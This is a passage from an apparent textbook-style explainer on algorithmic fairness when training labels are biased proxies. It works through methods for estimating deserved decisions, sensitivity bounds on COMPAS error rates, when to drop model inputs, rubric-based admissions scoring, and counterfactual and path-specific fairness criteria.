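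Without the assumptions, there are too many unknowns. Applicants with the same qualifications apart from quality fall into four kinds, one for each combination of group and quality, so the records provide four acceptance rates. Each kind has an unknown share of deserving people and two unknown error rates, one for deserving people and one for undeserving people. The four acceptance rates therefore give only four equations for 12 unknowns.

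The same-desert assumption reduces the four shares to two, one for each quality level. The one-way-errors assumption sets four of the eight error rates to zero. The neutral-quality assumption reduces the other four to two: α, the share of deserving people in B whom the employer rejects, and β, the share of undeserving people in A whom the employer accepts. That leaves four unknowns, and the four equations have a single solution.

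Write t for the share of deserving people at a given quality level. The acceptance rates at that level are

- in B: t(1 − α)
- in A: t + β(1 − t)

Suppose 30% of low-quality and 60% of high-quality applicants deserve acceptance, α is 20% and β is 10%. The records then show these acceptance rates:

| | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|
| Group B | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Group A | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Someone who sees only this table can recover the original figures. In B, the acceptance rate doubles from low to high quality. Discrimination reduces both rates in the same proportion, so the share of deserving people must double too. In A, the rejection rate falls from 0.63 to 0.36, a ratio of 4/7. Favouritism reduces both rejection rates in the same proportion, so the share of *undeserving* people must fall by the same ratio. The only shares of deserving people that meet both conditions are 30%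 and 60%.

The general formula combines these two steps. Let a and b be the acceptance rates in A and B, with L for low and H for high quality. Then

t_L = b_L(a_H − a_L) / [b_H(1 − a_L) − b_L(1 − a_H)],

and the formula for t_H is the same except that it starts with b_H instead of b_L. In the example, t_L = 0.24 × 0.27 / 0.216 = 0.3 and t_H = 0.48 × 0.27 / 0.216 = 0.6. The error rates follow from these, since α = 1 − 0.24/0.3 = 20% and β = (0.37 − 0.3)/0.7 = 10%. If there are equally many applicants of each kind, 7.25% of all decisions are undeserved.

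Real data contain many other qualifications and a limited number of people, so Zhang and colleagues use a statistical model that estimates all the rates together and keeps each between 0 and 1.

### Tests on simulated data and résumés

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, in which they knew what everyone deserved. They measured accuracy by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. With 4,000 people and all three assumptions true, the results were:

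| Method | AUC for deserved decisions | AUC for recorded decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Desert method | 0.820 | 0.606 |
| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | 0.795 | 0.676 |
| Ordinary model without the group | 0.766 | 0.628 |
| Ordinary model with the group | 0.603 | 0.772 |

The model that best predicted the recorded decisions was the least accurate at predicting the deserved ones. The desert method's lead over reweighting is small, though, for a simulation built to fit the desert method's assumptions.

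They then reanalysed an experiment from Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). The experimenters had sent 4,870 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each a white-sounding or a Black-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of those with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The experimenters had also classified each résumé as high or low quality, which provided the extra characteristic that the method needs.

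Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.61% of the employers' decisions, or about 78 of 4,870, were undeserved (95% confidence interval: 0.85% to 2.36%).

This figure adds little to what the experiment had already shown. The experiment randomly assigned each kind of name to half of the résumés. If what applicants deserve doesn't depend on their names and errors run only one way, the share of undeserved decisions must be half the gap in callback rates. The gap was 3.2 percentage points, so the share would be 1.6 percent.

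The same 1.6% could result from very different behaviour. If all the errors were discrimination, employers passed over a third of the deserving applicants with Black names. If they were all favouritism, employers called back about 3% of the undeserving applicants with white names. The method separates the two by using the difference that quality makes. Zhang and colleagues found mostly discrimination and hardly any favouritism. For a cluster of 100 to 200 applicants, nearly all applying for sales representative jobs, they estimated that a deserving applicant with a Black name had about a 60% chance of being passed over.

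They also compared the callbacks that different models would recommend, keeping the total number fixed. An ordinary model would reject 65% of the résumés with Black names that the desert method would select, reweighting would reject 51%, and a model that did not use the name would reject 34%. Nobody knows which of these résumés deserved a callback, so the comparison shows only how much the methods' recommendations differ.

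### What happens if the assumptions are wrong?

The four acceptance rates in the worked example could also come from an employer who makes no errors. Suppose 24% and 48% of B's applicants deserve acceptance, compared with 37% and 64% of A's, and the employer accepts exactly those people. The formula would still give 30% and 60%, wrongly indicating discrimination and favouritism. This could happen if B's schools award the same certificates as A's but teach less, so that applicants with equal qualifications on paper have unequal skill.

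The same-desert assumption is more plausible in the résumé experiment because the names were assigned at random. But employers may still draw different conclusions from identical résumés. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out in 1993 that abilities not listed on a résumé may vary more in one group than in another. An employer who wants only outstanding people would then have a reason to prefer the more variable group, even if the averages are equal. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, shows how to correct for this. The correction also relies on differences in applicants' quality, but it needs its own outside assumption.

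Small violations of the assumption that errors run one way do less harm. Some are almost certain, because employers make ordinary mistakes about everybody. Suppose the employer in the worked example also accepts 5% of the undeserving people in B and rejects 5% of the deserving people in A. The formula then gives 33% and 59% instead of 30% and 60%. It underestimates the errors more seriously, putting discrimination at 16% and favouritism at 4%. When Zhang and colleagues set these extra error rates to 10% in their simulation, the 95% confidence interval for the share of undeserved decisions contained the true value only about 84% of the time.

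The neutral-quality assumption is the most doubtful one in the résumé study. Zhang and colleagues defend it by pointing out that employers never saw the quality grade. But that also means the grade can be related to callbacks only through things employers did see. The method already accounts for the main ones, such as experience and honours. That leaves details the analysis omits, such as an email address, which most high-quality résumés had and most others lacked. For the assumption to hold, these details must influence callbacks without influencing discrimination.

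There is some evidence against this. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that better résumés raised the callback rate by 27% for white names, from 8.5% to 10.8%, but by only 8% for Black names, from 6.2% to 6.7%. If discrimination and favouritism were the same for every résumé, the three assumptions would require the proportional increase to be at least as large for Black names. Putting the four averages into the formula gives the impossible result that nearly a quarter of the résumés deserved a callback although employers supposedly rejected no deserving white applicant.

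This casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' finding that there was little favouritism. It doesn't refute their analysis, because the increase for Black names was small enough to be due to chance, and they let discrimination vary with the job and the applicant's other qualifications. But suppose the employer in the worked example rejects 20% of B's deserving low-quality applicants and 30% of the deserving high-quality ones. B's acceptance rates are then 0.24 and 0.42, and the formula gives 34% for discrimination and 1% for favouritism, although favouritism is really 10%. If employers discount good credentials on résumés with Black names, the estimates from the real data could be wrong in the same way.

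An analyst can check some consequences of the assumptions. At each quality level, A's acceptance rate must be at least as high as B's, and quality must change the acceptance rate in the same direction in both groups. But each of the three violations in the worked example passes these checks.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend *sensitivity analysis*, which means recalculating the result for different degrees of violation. For each assumption, they provide a formula with extra terms that the analyst fills in. In the last example, an analyst who guessed correctly how discrimination varied with quality would get the correct figures, 30% and 60%. For the résumés, they report that mild or moderate violations changed the results little, but severe ones could change them substantially.

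### Can desert be a measurable variable?

Zhang and colleagues expect some readers to find the desert decision "metaphysical or unverifiable". They reply that the idea can deepen our understanding of fairness and lead to useful statistical methods. These are good reasons to study it, but they don't show that the method measures what people deserve.

Doctors can estimate a hidden variable, such as how many people have a disease, from several imperfect tests, and a better test may later show whether they were right. But no later test can show whether an applicant deserved a callback. Zhang and colleagues' loan example avoids this problem because the bank scores applicants by a fixed rule, but anyone can apply that rule directly, so nothing needs to be estimated.

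Under the one-way assumption, employers never reject a deserving member of the advantaged group, group A. If they also show no favouritism, a "deserved" decision is the one employers would have made if the applicant had been in group A. This is a meaningful standard, and a court deciding a discrimination case might apply it. The method is easier to defend as an estimate of this than as an estimate of true merit. But the standard accepts every judgement that employers apply to both groups. If employers reject everyone with a career gap, although such people do the job equally well, the method would count all of these rejections as deserved.

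The theories of opportunity discussed earlier disagree about whether group membership should affect what a person deserves, and the method can't settle that. An analyst who thinks members of B deserve extra support can include it in the formula for violations of same desert, but must decide how much in advance.

### How much label bias would change the verdict?

Another approach is to leave the records uncorrected and ask how wrong they would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this approach to arrest records.

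They suppose that some white defendants reoffended without being arrested. To keep the calculation simple, they assume that there were no false arrests and that the records of Black defendants are complete. If a group has N recorded non-reoffenders, of whom F have high scores, and h of the N secretly reoffended, the true false positive rate is between

(F − h)/(N − h) and F/(N − h).

It reaches the lower limit if all the hidden reoffenders had high scores and the upper limit if none did.

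One use of this is to test the claim that COMPAS's unequal error rates merely reflect unequal base rates. If the true rate among white defendants was 51%, as among Black defendants, and not the 39% in ProPublica's counts, about 296 white reoffenders must have escaped arrest. The error rates would then be:

| | Black | White, by the records | White, if the 296 had high scores | White, if the 296 had low scores |
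|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 4% | 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% | 60% |

White defendants would still have far fewer false alarms and more missed reoffenders, no matter which of them had reoffended without being arrested. So COMPAS would have unequal error rates at this cutoff even if policing caused the entire difference in base rates.

The evidence that COMPAS is calibrated is much more fragile. A standard statistical test shows no significant difference in recorded reoffending rates between Black and white defendants with the same score. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the test would show a significant difference if 20 of the white defendants, less than 1% of them, had reoffended without being recorded. This is a worst case, in which all 20 have a score of 8, where the recorded rates already differed most. If at most 10% of the reoffenders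 at any score could be unrecorded, it would take 30.

Biased records can also make a calibrated tool look miscalibrated. Using data from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, Fogliato and colleagues built a risk tool that seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk, because they were rearrested less often than Black offenders with the same score. The data contained 31,607 white offenders, of whom 13,552 had a recorded new offence. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being caught, the tool could have been calibrated. Those 1,001 would be 3% of the white offenders and 6.9% of the white reoffenders, including those not caught. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores would have been a mistake, and would have widened the gap between the races.

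Whether 6.9% is realistic depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, limited evidence suggests that unequal policing has little effect on arrests. Unequal policing is therefore a stronger objection to a tool that predicts arrests of any kind than to one that predicts arrests for violence.

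Because this approach assumes so little, the possible answers cover a wide range. Measured against the records, COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants. If 12% of them were hidden reoffenders, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.51, hardly better than guessing, to 0.84. Narrowing the range requires evidence about which offenders escape arrest. Fogliato and colleagues suggest looking for it in studies that ask people about their own offending and in research on wrongful arrests and convictions.

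## Which inputs should be left out when the target is a biased proxy?

An employer who has no better target than managers' ratings, and can't reliably correct them, can still choose which facts about applicants the model uses. The usual advice is to use everything. Julian Nyarko, a law professor, describes this view in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024). On this view, researchers should use sunspots, shoe size or the price of coffee if they help to predict reoffending, and including them does no harm if they don't.

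### When does more information help?

The advice is sound if the label is the true outcome. With enough data, a model can learn to ignore a useless input, so adding one never makes its predictions worse. With little data, a model may fit chance patterns, but collecting more data solves that problem.

The advice also holds for some kinds of error in the labels. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider a label that equals the true outcome plus an error unrelated to the inputs. A model trained on such labels predicts the average true outcome for people with the same inputs, plus the average error. Since the average error is the same for everyone, an extra input helps just as much as it would with perfect labels. An extra input also helps if managers overlook a random quarter of all qualified people, whatever their inputs,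 because that lowers everyone's chance of being recorded as qualified by the same proportion.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that in linear regression, training on a proxy makes predictions of the true outcome less accurate when the proxy's error is correlated with the inputs. In that case, adding an input can make the predictions worse.

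### Two people with four arrests each

Suppose a court wants to predict how many offences two people will commit, but its data record only arrests. Each person has four past arrests. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where half of all offences lead to arrest, and the other in a lightly policed one, where a quarter do. In both neighbourhoods, the average person with a record commits eight offences. People who offended more than average in the past tend to offend closer to the average in future, and in this example they move half the distance.

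| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 4 | 4 |
| Past offences | 8 | 16 |
| Future offences | 8 | 12 |
| Future arrests | 4 | 3 |

If there are equal numbers of each kind of person, a model given only their past arrests predicts 3.5 future arrests for everyone. A model also given the neighbourhood correctly predicts 4 for the first person and 3 for the second. It predicts arrests better, but a court relying on it would treat the first person as the greater risk, although the second will commit 50% more offences.

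If the court had records of offences to use as the target, it should include the neighbourhood as an input, because four arrests mean 8 offences in one neighbourhood and 16 in the other. Including it makes the predictions misleading only because the target is arrests. Leaving it out is therefore the second-best option, for a court that can't change the target.

The example also assumes that the two neighbourhoods have the same average. If the average in the heavily policed one were 20 offences, the first person would commit 14 and have 7 arrests. Living there would then be associated with more arrests and more offences, and using the neighbourhood as an input would help the court rank the two people correctly.

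### The theorem

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general result. Let Y* be the true outcome, Y the proxy, X the inputs the model will use in any case, and Z the input in doubt. The full model predicts the proxy from X and Z, and the short model predicts it from X alone. Both have unlimited data. Measured against the true outcome, their average squared errors differ by

error of full model − error of short model = G − 2C.

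The two terms are:

- G = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)], the amount by which Z improves predictions of the *proxy*. It is never negative, and anyone with the data can estimate it.
- C = E[Cov(full model's prediction, Y* | X)], which is positive if, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions from the full model tend to have higher true outcomes. Estimating it requires the true outcome.

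In the example, G is 0.25 and C is −1, so the full model's error is larger by 2.25. If the proxy were the true outcome, C would equal G and the full model would have the smaller error. But if C is zero or negative, the short model has the smaller error, and its advantage grows as Z predicts the proxy better. An analyst who sees only the proxy would take that better prediction as a reason to use the full model.

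A simpler test applies when Z is a single variable and each unit of it changes the full model's prediction by the same amount. The analyst should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is correlated with the proxy but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction. The analyst can measure the correlation with the proxy but not the one with the true outcome, because arrest records don't show whether people from heavily policed areas offend more or less than others with the same number of arrests.

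This sign condition covers only the clearest cases. In the same setting, the formula implies that Z improves the model only if it shifts the true outcome in the same direction as it shifts the proxy, and by more than half as much. Suppose that, among otherwise similar applicants, a career gap lowers the chance of a good rating by 20 percentage points. The employer should leave the gap out if it lowers the chance of being able to do the job by 5 points, even though it carries some real information, but should keep it if it lowers that chance by 15 points.

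A simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrates how much the sign condition can miss. They set the effects of neighbourhood on arrests, behaviour on arrests, and past behaviour on future behaviour to 0.4 on a standardized scale, and vary the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour. Their equations imply that the sign condition holds only while this last effect is below about 0.09, but that the short model, which omits neighbourhood, is more accurate until the effect reaches about 0.38. Leaving neighbourhood out can therefore improve accuracy even when neighbourhood affects behaviour almost as strongly as it affects arrests.

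### Which way are arrests biased?

The arrest rates in the worked example are close to real ones. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) studied violent crimes that police in 16 US states recorded from 2007 to 2016. In Nashville, 54% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 26% in Memphis. A tool trained on rearrests from both cities would underestimate how often people in Memphis reoffend.

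Across the 16 states, arrests followed 56% of violent crimes with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender, the reverse of the pattern critics of arrest data usually describe. The gap was large for aggravated assault (62% and 44%) and robbery (36% and 19%), but small for rape (27% and 25%). Much of it arose because arrest rates were lower in places where more offenders were Black. Police identified 89% of the offenders in Memphis as Black, compared with 57% in Nashville, but within each city they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

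Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or people who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute. The data include only crimes known to the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes.

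For drug offences and drunk driving, the bias is in the opposite direction. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates arrest rates by race, sex and age from national surveys, and finds that Black men who commit these offences are more likely to be arrested than white men who do.

Leaving out location can therefore lower Black defendants' scores for one kind of crime and raise them for another. Suppose people in Memphis and Nashville with the same arrest record were equally likely to commit another assault. A model that uses the city as an input would give people in Memphis lower scores, because a smaller share of assaults there lead to arrest. Removing the city would make the model more accurate about assaults, but it would also raise scores in Memphis, where a larger share of offenders are Black. A choice of inputs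 that makes predictions of the true outcome more accurate can thus widen the gap between groups.

The number of past arrests is a biased input, and leaving out the neighbourhood doesn't remove that bias. Zilka and colleagues used the records of 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, to calculate the scores that four risk tools in current use would assign them. None of the tools uses race. Black people scored higher than white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrests, by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range.

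They then estimated how many offences went unrecorded by dividing arrests by the arrest rate, as in the worked example, and assigned these offences at random within each demographic group, with more going to people with more arrests. When they matched people on estimated offences instead of arrests, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. It changed little when they varied their assumptions about who committed the unrecorded offences. But the national surveys may not reflect policing in Harris County, and the estimates for Hispanic people were too unstable to support a conclusion.

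*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) traces this kind of bias in COMPAS to the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. Choosing inputs carefully can reduce the damage from that decision but can't undo it.

### Felony arrests and health costs

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their result on two datasets. One contains 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Both models predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and the full model also uses whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district.

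Nobody knows which of these people committed new offences, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated the offences. They assumed that the chance of a new offence depends on age, past arrests and district, with ρ representing the district's effect. For a 30-year-old with one past arrest, the chance is 31% outside the heavily policed districts. Inside them, it is 14% if ρ is −1 and 55% if ρ is 1.

The short model predicts the simulated offences better when ρ is negative, and the full model predicts them better when ρ is sufficiently positive. These results depend on assumptions about offending and are not evidence of which assumption is true, so a county that wanted to use them would have to justify the value of ρ it chose.

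The other dataset comes from the study of the algorithm that used medical cost as a proxy for health need. It includes a measure of need, so the result can be checked without a simulation. To protect patients' privacy, the public version contains artificial records that imitate the real ones. Both models predict the next year's medical costs. The full model uses 150 inputs, which describe patients' current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The short model uses only the 128 that describe current health.

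Zanger-Tishler and colleagues counted how many of each model's top-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The short model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size. It also selected more Black patients. Among equally ill patients, high past costs partly reflect good access to care, which predicts future costs better than it predicts future illness.

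A hospital with these data should train the model on health, since that is the better target. The experiment is useful because it shows what a hospital with only cost data could gain by dropping inputs. Its weakness is that the count of chronic diseases is itself an imperfect measure of need.

To decide whether to include an input, someone who lacks data on the true outcome can collect it for a small sample. Seventy carefully tested applicants may be too few to train a model on but enough to compare two existing models. Another option is to simulate the outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and see whether the decision depends on them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also advise particular caution with inputs that have no direct bearing on the risk, since they often add little accuracy about the true outcome and may add bias.

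### Inputs that reveal a person's group

If managers underrate everyone in group B, a model can learn to do the same only if its inputs reveal who belongs to B. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tests how much this matters. The experimenters changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, trained models on the result, and tested them on the original labels. They also measured how well the inputs predict the group, using AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The last three columns show the gap between the groups' true positive rates, in percentage points:

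| Data and groups | How well inputs reveal the group | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| High income, men and women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| COMPAS, white and Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The changed labels widened the gap far more when the inputs revealed the group. This effect shrank when the experimenters removed the inputs most closely correlated with the group, one at a time.

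The gap between the groups stays small partly because the model rejects qualified people in both. In the COMPAS and employment data, the wrong labels lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate too. A model that can't distinguish the groups applies the managers' prejudice to everyone who resembles a member of B.

Removing such inputs can also backfire when a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) models a decision-maker who has mistaken beliefs about a group and receives predictions from a machine. If the machine leaves out inputs closely tied to the group, its predictions may contain less information about how the groups really differ, and disparities may grow. But the model assumes that the machine was trained on unbiased data, so its results don't support keeping these inputs when the labels are biased.

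### Starting from what is relevant

With text, even listing the inputs that reveal a group is hard. Calvin Isley, Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel study this problem in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. Isley and colleagues treated these scores as the truth, then added bias by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount, with b between 0 and 2.5.

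A common way to use essays, letters and CVs in a model is to convert them into *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Isley and colleagues did this and left out gender as an input, but the embeddings still predicted gender almost perfectly (AUC 99.6%).

To measure the resulting bias, they made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and other cues, as in the experiment with Black and white names on résumés. The average advantage of the male version in predicted score should be

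−0.67 + 2b × 0.912.

The 0.912 is the change in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man when the version switches from female to male. With b = 1, the male version gains about 1.2 points, and with b = 2.5 it gains about 3.9. The measured bias matched the formula almost exactly. If the programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women would fall to almost zero at b = 2.5, and the true scores of the admitted class would fall too.

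The −0.67 means that the model favoured women when nobody had added bias. This is probably because the embeddings missed some qualities that officers value and that are more common among women, so the model used gender as a stand-in. The bias nearly disappeared once Isley and colleagues added better information about applicants' qualifications. Amazon's CV-screening tool might have penalized women for a similar reason, even if past hiring decisions were fair. Leaving out relevant inputs can therefore create bias, as can including the wrong ones.

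Their alternative was a *rubric* of 396 items that admissions staff considered relevant: 335 on academic record, 39 on letters of recommendation, 14 on essays and 8 on work history. A language model scored every application on each item, and a simple statistical model then predicted the officers' scores from these ratings instead of from the embeddings.

They compared the rubric with three other remedies:

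- **Redaction** removes names, pronouns and other signs of gender before creating the embeddings.
- **Marginalization** scores the male and female versions of each application and averages the two.
- **Orthogonalization** strips the embeddings of everything statistically associated with gender. Isley and colleagues criticized it on theoretical grounds and did not include it in the experiment.

| Method | Gap between male and female versions | Women admitted | Quality of the class |
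|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings alone | Grows with the added bias | Almost none at b = 2.5 | Falls as bias grows |
| Redaction | None, by design | Generally fewer than with marginalization | Generally lower than with marginalization |
| Marginalization | None, by design | Substantially fewer than with the rubric | Lower than with the rubric |
| Orthogonalization (theory only) | No effect of the added bias | Same share as among applicants | Suffers if one group is stronger |
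| Rubric | Almost none | Closest to balance at every level of bias | Highest at every level of bias |

Redaction passes the test with male and female versions because it removes the cues that the test changes. But a model could still identify gender from subtler traces in the redacted texts, with an AUC of 81.2%. A model trained on the biased labels can use those traces to reproduce the bias, so a zero in the second column doesn't show that a method is unbiased.

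Marginalization fails for a different reason. The embeddings favoured women because they did not capture some of women's real strengths. Averaging the two versions removes this advantage without adding the missing information, so qualified women are disadvantaged.

Orthogonalization makes predictions independent of gender, so it has the same drawback as independence when one group is better qualified. Isley and colleagues add that the method might count as illegal gender balancing.

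The experiment also confirms the theorem. A model that used both the embeddings and the rubric predicted the biased scores better than one that used the rubric alone, but it predicted the original scores worse. Among people with the same rubric ratings, the embeddings add little information about the officers' original judgement and a lot about gender.

### What a rubric can't settle

The experiment favours the rubric in one respect, because admissions staff helped to write it and the officers' own scores served as the truth. The results show that a rubric can recover the officers' judgement from distorted records, but not that it finds the best students. The class chosen with the rubric also did better on grades and standardized test scores, which is some independent support. But if the officers undervalue applicants with career gaps, a model that reproduces their scores will undervalue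 them too.

The added bias was also the simplest kind, since it depended only on gender. Real prejudice may depend on the items in the rubric. Isley and colleagues point out that if women do more public service, biased scores may lead a model to give public service too little weight.

Suppose public service is worth 1 point, 60% of women and 20% of men have done it, and there are as many women as men. If officers take 1 point off every woman's score, a model whose only input is public service will give it 0.58 points, because women are three-quarters of the people who have done it but only a third of those who haven't. Switching the names on an application doesn't change its record of public service, so comparing the model's scores for male and female versions won't reveal this bias. In the experiment, the share of women that the rubric selected stayed stable as the added bias grew, so this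 effect seems to have been small there. It could be larger with a short rubric or one whose items differ more between men and women.

Developing a rubric also takes time and expertise. Isley and colleagues studied the programme's guidelines, watched officers at work, took part in committee discussions and reviewed cases in which the language model and human readers disagreed. They think the effort has the side benefit of making staff discuss which factors should count.

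People can disagree about the result of that discussion. For example, the rubric includes the rank of an applicant's previous university, which may be a fair sign of academic preparation but may also reflect what the applicant's parents could afford. Someone who thinks admissions should discount such advantages would leave the rank out even if it predicted success perfectly. The rubric also excludes group membership, although some people consider some uses of it fair.

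## May a predictor use group membership, or traits that it shapes?

Whether a model may use a person's group depends on what a fair prediction should follow. Suppose an aptitude test covers topics that group A's schools teach and group B's don't. Among applicants who score 60, 50% of those from A and 70% of those from B can do the job, because B's applicants reached that score with less help. If equal numbers from each group score 60, a model that uses only the score predicts a 60% chance for all of them, while one that also uses group membership predicts 50% for A's applicants and 70% for B's.

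If fairness means accuracy about the true outcome, the employer should use the second model, because the first underrates everyone in B with that score. But the same reasoning applies if the percentages are reversed, and then the second model rates an applicant from B lower because other members of B did badly. The employer can reply that every input works like this, since using a test score also means judging people by how others with the same score turned out. It would be better to use a more thorough test, because group membership might then no longer improve the predictions.

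This permission assumes that the labels are good. If managers underrate group B, group membership is one of the inputs to leave out, because a model could use it to reproduce their bias.

People who want to set aside unjustly caused merit object to using much more than group membership itself. In the example with 1,000 places, B's schools were worse, so only 400 of B's applicants are qualified. Deleting the group from the application form doesn't correct for that, and neither does a perfect test of present ability, because group membership has shaped that ability too. On this view, the employer may also have to ignore ordinary qualifications.

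### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a definition. A prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. To check this, an analyst needs a causal model, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each effect. The model also contains *background variables*, U, which nothing else in the diagram causes and which usually nobody observes. A predictor is *counterfactually fair* if, for every prediction y and every other group a′,

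P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The subscript A←a′ means that the analyst changes the person's group to a′ and recalculates everything that depends on it.

One of their examples is an insurer that wants to predict car accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents:

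group → red car ← aggressiveness → accidents

Suppose a person's liking for red cars equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 if they belong to the group. For a member whose liking is 5, the calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background variable. The person's aggressiveness must be 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change the person's group.
3. Recalculate. Outside the group, the same person's liking for red cars would have been 3.

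A price based only on a liking for red cars would change with the driver's group, so it is unfair, while a price based on aggressiveness would stay the same. But the insurer can't see aggressiveness and has to infer it from both the car and the group. Kusner and colleagues point out that, in a linear model, an ordinary regression that includes race makes this inference, while one that omits race charges the group too much. A criterion meant to remove the influence of race can therefore require the insurer to collect data on race.

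In general, a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not downstream of the group in the diagram. It may use a downstream variable only if the group's influence cancels out, as it does when the insurer subtracts the 2.

For the employer with 1,000 places, the diagram might be

group → schooling → qualification ← talent and effort.

A predictor may use only talent and effort here, and only if group membership doesn't affect them, which is doubtful if poor schools discourage people. Suppose 400 of A's 600 qualified applicants would have qualified even at B's schools. The most accurate counterfactually fair rule hires those 400 and B's 400 qualified applicants. It then fills the last 200 places by lottery from the 200 people in each group who qualify only with good schooling. About 100 of these hires come from B and can't do the job. The employer therefore hires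 about 500 people from each group, and about 900 of the 1,000 are qualified, as under Roemer's proposal. But to apply this rule, the employer would need to know which of A's qualified applicants would have failed to qualify at a worse school, and no record contains that information.

### Why the recorded outcome is suspect

Kusner and colleagues distrust the recorded outcome for two reasons. One is that the records can be wrong, as arrest data can be when a city polices some neighbourhoods more heavily than others.

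The other reason applies even when the records are accurate. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away members of a group, who then lose their income and default on loans. The defaults are real, and a lender could predict them correctly. Counterfactual fairness still rules out the perfect predictor, because some of these people would have repaid if they had belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence, so their criterion is "bias transforming" in Wachter and colleagues' sense.

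They still use the record, training the model to predict it as well as the permitted variables allow. If managers mark down members of B, the model can't learn whom to mark down, so it spreads the penalty evenly over both groups. The predictions would still reflect a prejudice against something unrelated to the group, such as a regional accent equally common in both.

Their main test predicts law students' first-year grades from college grades and admission test scores, both of which depend on race and sex in their diagram. One version of the model uses only the part of those grades and scores that race and sex don't explain, or how far a student is above or below others of the same race and sex. Its typical error was 0.92 on a standardized scale of grades, compared with 0.87 for a model with all the inputs and 0.89 for one that omitted race and sex. It is hard to judge how much this loss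 of accuracy matters, because the errors are measured against first-year grades, which may themselves reflect injustice.

### Allowing some routes and blocking others

Few people would accept a ban on every trait that group membership shapes. A fire service needs people who can carry hoses and casualties, and men are on average stronger than women. If sex affects strength, a service that follows a counterfactually fair rule has to judge women's strength relative to other women's and men's relative to other men's. It could then hire a woman who can't carry the load over a man who can.

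*Path-specific* criteria block only those causal routes that someone has judged unfair. Suppose the fire service gives applicants their strength test result plus 5 points for each year as a volunteer firefighter, and volunteer stations have rarely accepted women. Sex can then affect an applicant's score in three ways:

- sex → strength → test result → score (allowed)
- sex → years as a volunteer → score (blocked)
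- sex → score (blocked)

Maria scored 70 on the test and has no volunteer experience. According to the causal model, a man with the same background would have scored 80 and volunteered for two years.

| | Test result | Years as a volunteer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's actual record | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Sex changed along every route | 80 | 2 | 90 |
| Sex changed along blocked routes only | 70 | 2 | 80 |

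A path-specific criterion compares the first row with the last. The scores differ, so the rule fails. If the service stops counting volunteer years, both scores are 70 and the rule passes. It still isn't counterfactually fair, since Maria would have scored 80 as a man.

The quality of the criterion depends on the choice of causal routes. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a *bias* as an unjustified direct causal effect and a *disparity* as any effect that passes through a bias. They stress that data can't determine which effects are justified. If unfair treatment makes women scientists publish less, and a university then appoints the people who publish most, selecting by publications may be justified, but the appointments still contain a gender disparity.

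The employer who hires 600 people from A and 400 from B is in the same position as the university. With this vocabulary, people can agree that the hiring is unbiased and the result is unfair, but still disagree about whether the employer should do anything about it.

### What causal criteria do to decisions

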